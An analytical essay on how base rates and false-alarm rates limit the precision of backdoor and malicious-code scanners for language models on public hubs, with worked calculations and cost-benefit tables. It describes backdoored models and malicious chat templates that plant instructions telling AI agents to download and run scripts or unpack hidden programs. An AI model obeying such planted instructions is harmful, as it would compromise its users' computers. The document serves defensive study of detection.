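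## What false alarms cost

Researchers usually test backdoor detectors on collections in which many of the models have backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues did too, but they consider their scanner well suited to public model repositories, where backdoored models are presumably much rarer. Even if a scanner seldom made mistakes, most of the models it flagged in such a repository would be clean, because there are so many clean models.

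### Precision when backdoors are rare

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $S$ the sensitivity and $F$ the false-alarm rate. Of all the models scanned, a share $\pi S$ have a backdoor and get flagged, and a share $(1-\pi)F$ are clean and get flagged anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

$$
\text{precision} = \frac{\pi S}{\pi S + (1-\pi)F}
$$

Nobody has measured how common backdoored models are, but suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner caught 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 88 per cent. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. In a repository of 100,000 models, it would then flag 88 of the 100 backdoored models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 88 of the 1,087 flags would be correct, a precision of about 8 per cent.

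Catching every backdoor would raise precision to only 9 per cent, whereas halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 15 per cent. The table shows precision under other assumptions, with sensitivity fixed at 88 per cent.

| Base rate | False-alarm rate 20.6% | 1% | 0.088% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 8% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004% | 0.09% | 1% |

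The TransCelerate test reached a precision of 13 per cent, even though its false-alarm rate was much higher than 1 per cent, because 4 per cent of its sites had invented data.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports 97 per cent accuracy and a false-alarm rate below 2 per cent on 500 adapters, a fifth of them poisoned. A detector that caught 92 per cent of poisoned adapters and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of clean ones would roughly fit those figures. In the test collection, 92 per cent of the adapters it flagged would be poisoned, but that share would fall to about 4 per cent if only one adapter in 1,000 were poisoned. A detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate at that base rate.

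### What 13 clean models can establish

The false-alarm rate of 1 per cent was an assumption too. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner with a false-alarm rate of $F$ has a probability of $(1-F)^{13}$ of doing that by luck. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$
(1-F)^{13} = 0.05, \qquad F = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.206
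$$

The true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as 20.6 per cent. At a base rate of one in 1,000, precision would then be about 0.4 per cent, meaning that one flag in 235 would be correct.

For half of all flags to be right, the scanner must flag no more clean models than backdoored ones, which requires

$$
F = \frac{\pi S}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.878}{0.999} \approx 0.00088
$$

or about 0.09 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is this low, the scanner would have to pass $n$ clean models without an error, where

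$$
n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.00088)} \approx 3{,}400
$$

Training and checking 3,400 small models is feasible. Bulut trained and checked 1,520 fine-tunes of a 270-million-parameter model in 38.5 hours on one workstation, so 3,400 would take about 86 hours. For large models, it would take less computing to scan several thousand that other people have already uploaded. If nearly all of them are clean, the share that the scanner flags can't be much lower than its false-alarm rate. If a scanner flagged only two of 10,000 downloaded models, its false-alarm rate would therefore be low, even if nobody knew which of the models were clean.

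Bulut's own reviewer, which reads a summary of the change in the weights, flagged 2.2 per cent of 320 clean models, and the upper limit for this false alarm rate is 4.07 per cent. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, about 4 per cent of flagged models would be backdoored at the measured rate, and about 2 per cent at the upper limit.

Even a well-measured false-alarm rate may hold only for the kind of model used to measure it. Bulut also wrote a simple script that looks for suspicious words in the same summary. It flagged 26 of the 320 clean models, or 8 per cent. With the same threshold, it flagged 17 of 27 on a model with a billion parameters.

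### How common backdoored models are

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five misused the chat template, a small program in the model file that formats each conversation before the model reads it. In three of them, if a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The other two files had a Windows program hidden at the end, and their templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack it.

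Five in 3.27 million is about one in 655,000. But many repositories have no chat template, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that 572,184 templates were examined, which makes the rate about one in 114,000. Neither figure estimates how common backdoors in the weights are, because Düzgün's tool checks only templates and hidden bytes.

Researchers planted several of the known backdoors in the weights of public models. PoisonGPT was a demonstration in which somebody uploaded a model that gave false information, though AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* uses it as the example when it states that such an attack "has already happened in the wild". The backdoors in the Gaperon models and in the two models that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded were also experiments.

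The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team of the think tank IAPS, points out that nobody hears about the most successful sabotage operations, because victims are reluctant to admit them and attackers have no reason to publicize them.

The assumed base rate of one in 1,000 could therefore be far too high or far too low. If backdoors in weights were as rare as Düzgün's malicious templates, at one in 655,000, only about one in 7,500 flags from a scanner with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would be correct. The base rate also depends on the kind of model. An "uncensored" model from an account created last week deserves more suspicion than a well-known laboratory's official release.

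### Alarms on public model hubs

Hubs have long scanned model files for a simpler threat, hidden program code, and the alarms from these scans have been easier to count. Many developers share models in the pickle format, which can run code as soon as somebody opens the file. Loading an ordinary pickle model also runs some code, so a scanner has to distinguish harmful code from harmless code.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 such files in popular repositories. The hub had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", so about a third carried a warning. Qin and colleagues included files labelled "unsafe" in their own tests and counted them all as benign. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 benign models in these tests (25 per cent).

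The software company JFrog (2025) examined all the models that Hugging Face's pickle scanning had marked as unsafe, and found that more than 96 per cent were false alarms. One was a harmless test model whose name began "THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN". JFrog sells a competing scanner and benefits from such a finding, but the results of Qin and colleagues point the same way.

When most alarms are false, people may stop paying attention to them. According to JFrog, more than 28,000 models on the hub were marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and users ignored the label. JFrog gives no data on users' behaviour, but ignoring the label would be dangerous. One of the labelled models did run a command on the user's computer when used. The command only opened the calculator, but an attacker could have replaced it with one that installed malware.

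Despite all these warnings, scanners still missed real attacks. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alarm about Düzgün's malicious files, according to ThreatRoundup. Two of the models had clean templates when first uploaded, and the attacker added the malicious instructions a few days later. A hub that checked templates only at first upload would have passed them.

Some scanners also make files they cannot read look clean. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that one commercial scanner reports "No issue" for formats it does not support. A scanner can avoid this by reporting that it has no verdict, but then its error rates cover only the files it decides on. In *Beyond F1* (2026), the scanner ModelScan made no errors in the 67 cases it decided but left 68 others undecided, so its false-alarm rate of zero covers only about half the cases.

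### When a flag is worth investigating

Running a detector takes little time. Bulut's reviewer typically took 11.7 seconds per model. People take much longer to follow up the flags. If Hugging Face ran a scanner with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate over all its 3.27 million repositories, it would get about 32,700 false alarms. Checking them at half a working day each would keep one person busy for 74 years.

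False alarms also harm people outside the hub. A company may delay a release or withdraw a model that its customers depend on. A developer who is wrongly accused may lose users and has no good way to clear their name, because no test can prove that a model has no backdoor. Accusations can also go further than the evidence supports, as they did after CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek.

Missing a backdoor can do much more harm than a false alarm. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned training data and poisoned checkpoints can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands on its user's computer.

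A simple rule weighs these costs against each other. Investigating is worthwhile if

$$
p \times H > C
$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model has a backdoor, $H$ the harm that finding it would prevent, and $C$ the cost of looking. If a flag is the only evidence about a model, $p$ is the precision of the test.

The table applies the rule to three users of the same scanner, which again has a sensitivity of 88 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The starting probabilities and sums of money are invented for illustration.

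| User | $p$ before the test | $p$ after a flag | Harm | $p \times H$ after a flag | Cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hub, obscure model | 0.1% | 8% | $5,000 | $400 | $500 |
| Public hub, popular model | 0.1% | 8% | $5 million | $400,000 | $500 |
| Developer, its own model | 0.01% | 0.9% | $100 million | $870,000 | $100,000 |
| Agency, one critical system | 1% | 47% | $1 billion | $470 million | $1 million |

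The hub should investigate flags on popular models first. It can put off investigating flagged models with only a handful of downloads until more people start using them. Because 11 of every 12 flags are wrong, it should also investigate a flag before putting a public warning on the model.

The developer should investigate even though the flag is almost certainly false, because so many people will use the model. It can also do so more easily than anyone else, because it has the training data and checkpoints. But the flag would not justify postponing the release if the delay cost $5 million, because the expected harm is only $870,000. The developer could investigate while it prepares the release, and postpone only if further evidence raised the probability that the flag is correct above 5 per cent.

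For the agency, the expected harm before any test is $10 million, ten times the cost of investigating. It should investigate whether or not the scanner flags the system. If the scanner does not flag it, the probability of a backdoor falls from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent, but the expected harm is still $1.2 million, slightly more than the cost of investigating. This calculation assumes the backdoor is of a kind the scanner can find. If the attacker knows how to evade the scanner, a pass would barely lower the probability.

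The rule also assumes that an investigation would find the backdoor. If it would do so only half the time, it prevents half as much harm on average. An agency that fears a highly skilled attacker might therefore do better to spend its million dollars checking how the supplier trained the model than running more tests on the finished model.

### Why a second test helps only if it makes different mistakes

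A second test can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that a model has a backdoor divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the model fails two tests, the odds become

$$
\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{S_1}{F_1} \times \frac{S_2}{F_2}
$$

provided that the tests make their mistakes independently of each other.

In the repository of 100,000 models, the first test flagged 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones. A second, independent test with the same error rates would flag 77 of the 88 and about 10 of the 999. Precision would rise from 8 to 89 per cent, but the second test would miss 11 more backdoors, lowering overall sensitivity to 77 per cent. Since only 1,087 models need the second test, it can be far slower and use far more compute per model than the first.

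A second independent flag would also change the developer's decision about its release, because it would raise the probability of a backdoor from 0.9 per cent to 44 per cent. That is more than enough to justify a delay that costs $5 million.

A second test helps much less if it shares a weakness with the first. Bulut's reviewer flagged 12 of 960 clean models, and the script that reads the same summaries flagged 61. They had eight false alarms in common, when about one would be expected if their mistakes were independent. If the second test in the repository repeated two thirds of the first test's false alarms, as the script did with the reviewer's, both tests would flag 666 clean models along with the 77 backdoored ones, and precision would rise only to about 10 per cent.

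Repeating the same test helps even less. When Bulut had the reviewer judge 31 of the summaries a second time, each verdict matched the first, so most of the reviewer's mistakes seem to come from the summary rather than from chance.

The scanners for malicious code have the same problem. In *Beyond F1*, ModelAudit and Fickling each flagged all 50 harmless control files, because the files used a custom format that triggered both scanners. Treating their agreement as confirmation would have produced 50 false alarms. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling each flagged every benign file in the group that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". All three classify a file mainly by the names of the functions it loads, and some of those functions have both harmful and harmless uses.

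Adding a language model as a second check can make a scanner worse. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner for agent skills, which are files of instructions that teach an AI agent new tasks. The scanner flagged 33 of 60 harmless skills. With its optional language model switched on, it flagged 40, and its sensitivity fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The language model was small, and a stronger one might have done better. But false alarms could increase only because the language model could flag skills that the first check had passed. If a skill had to fail both checks to be flagged, adding the language model could not create more false alarms.

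A good second test therefore uses different evidence. Bulut's reviewer examined each model's weights and, separately, its outputs, and flagged 39 of the 47 backdoored models both times. It wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of clean models in one test and 0.6 per cent in the other. If those errors were independent, requiring both flags would give a precision of about 86 per cent if one model in 1,000 were backdoored. That is probably optimistic, because the same language model read both kinds of evidence and might misjudge them in the same way.

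For malicious code, the second step can be to examine what the code does. JFrog extracts the code from a flagged model and analyses how it uses the suspicious function. The company says that 96 per cent of "unsafe" flags are false and that its method removes 96 per cent of false alarms. If both figures are right, 100 flags contain four real threats and 96 false alarms. About four of those false alarms would remain after the second step, so about half of the remaining flags would be correct.

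The same approach can work for backdoors. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage detector. As Bulut summarises it, the first stage looks for suspicious changes in the weights, and the second searches only the flagged models for a trigger. An investigator can then test any candidate trigger. If Microsoft's scanner had flagged the clean model that came close to its cut-off, somebody could have checked the model's answers for harmful content within minutes.
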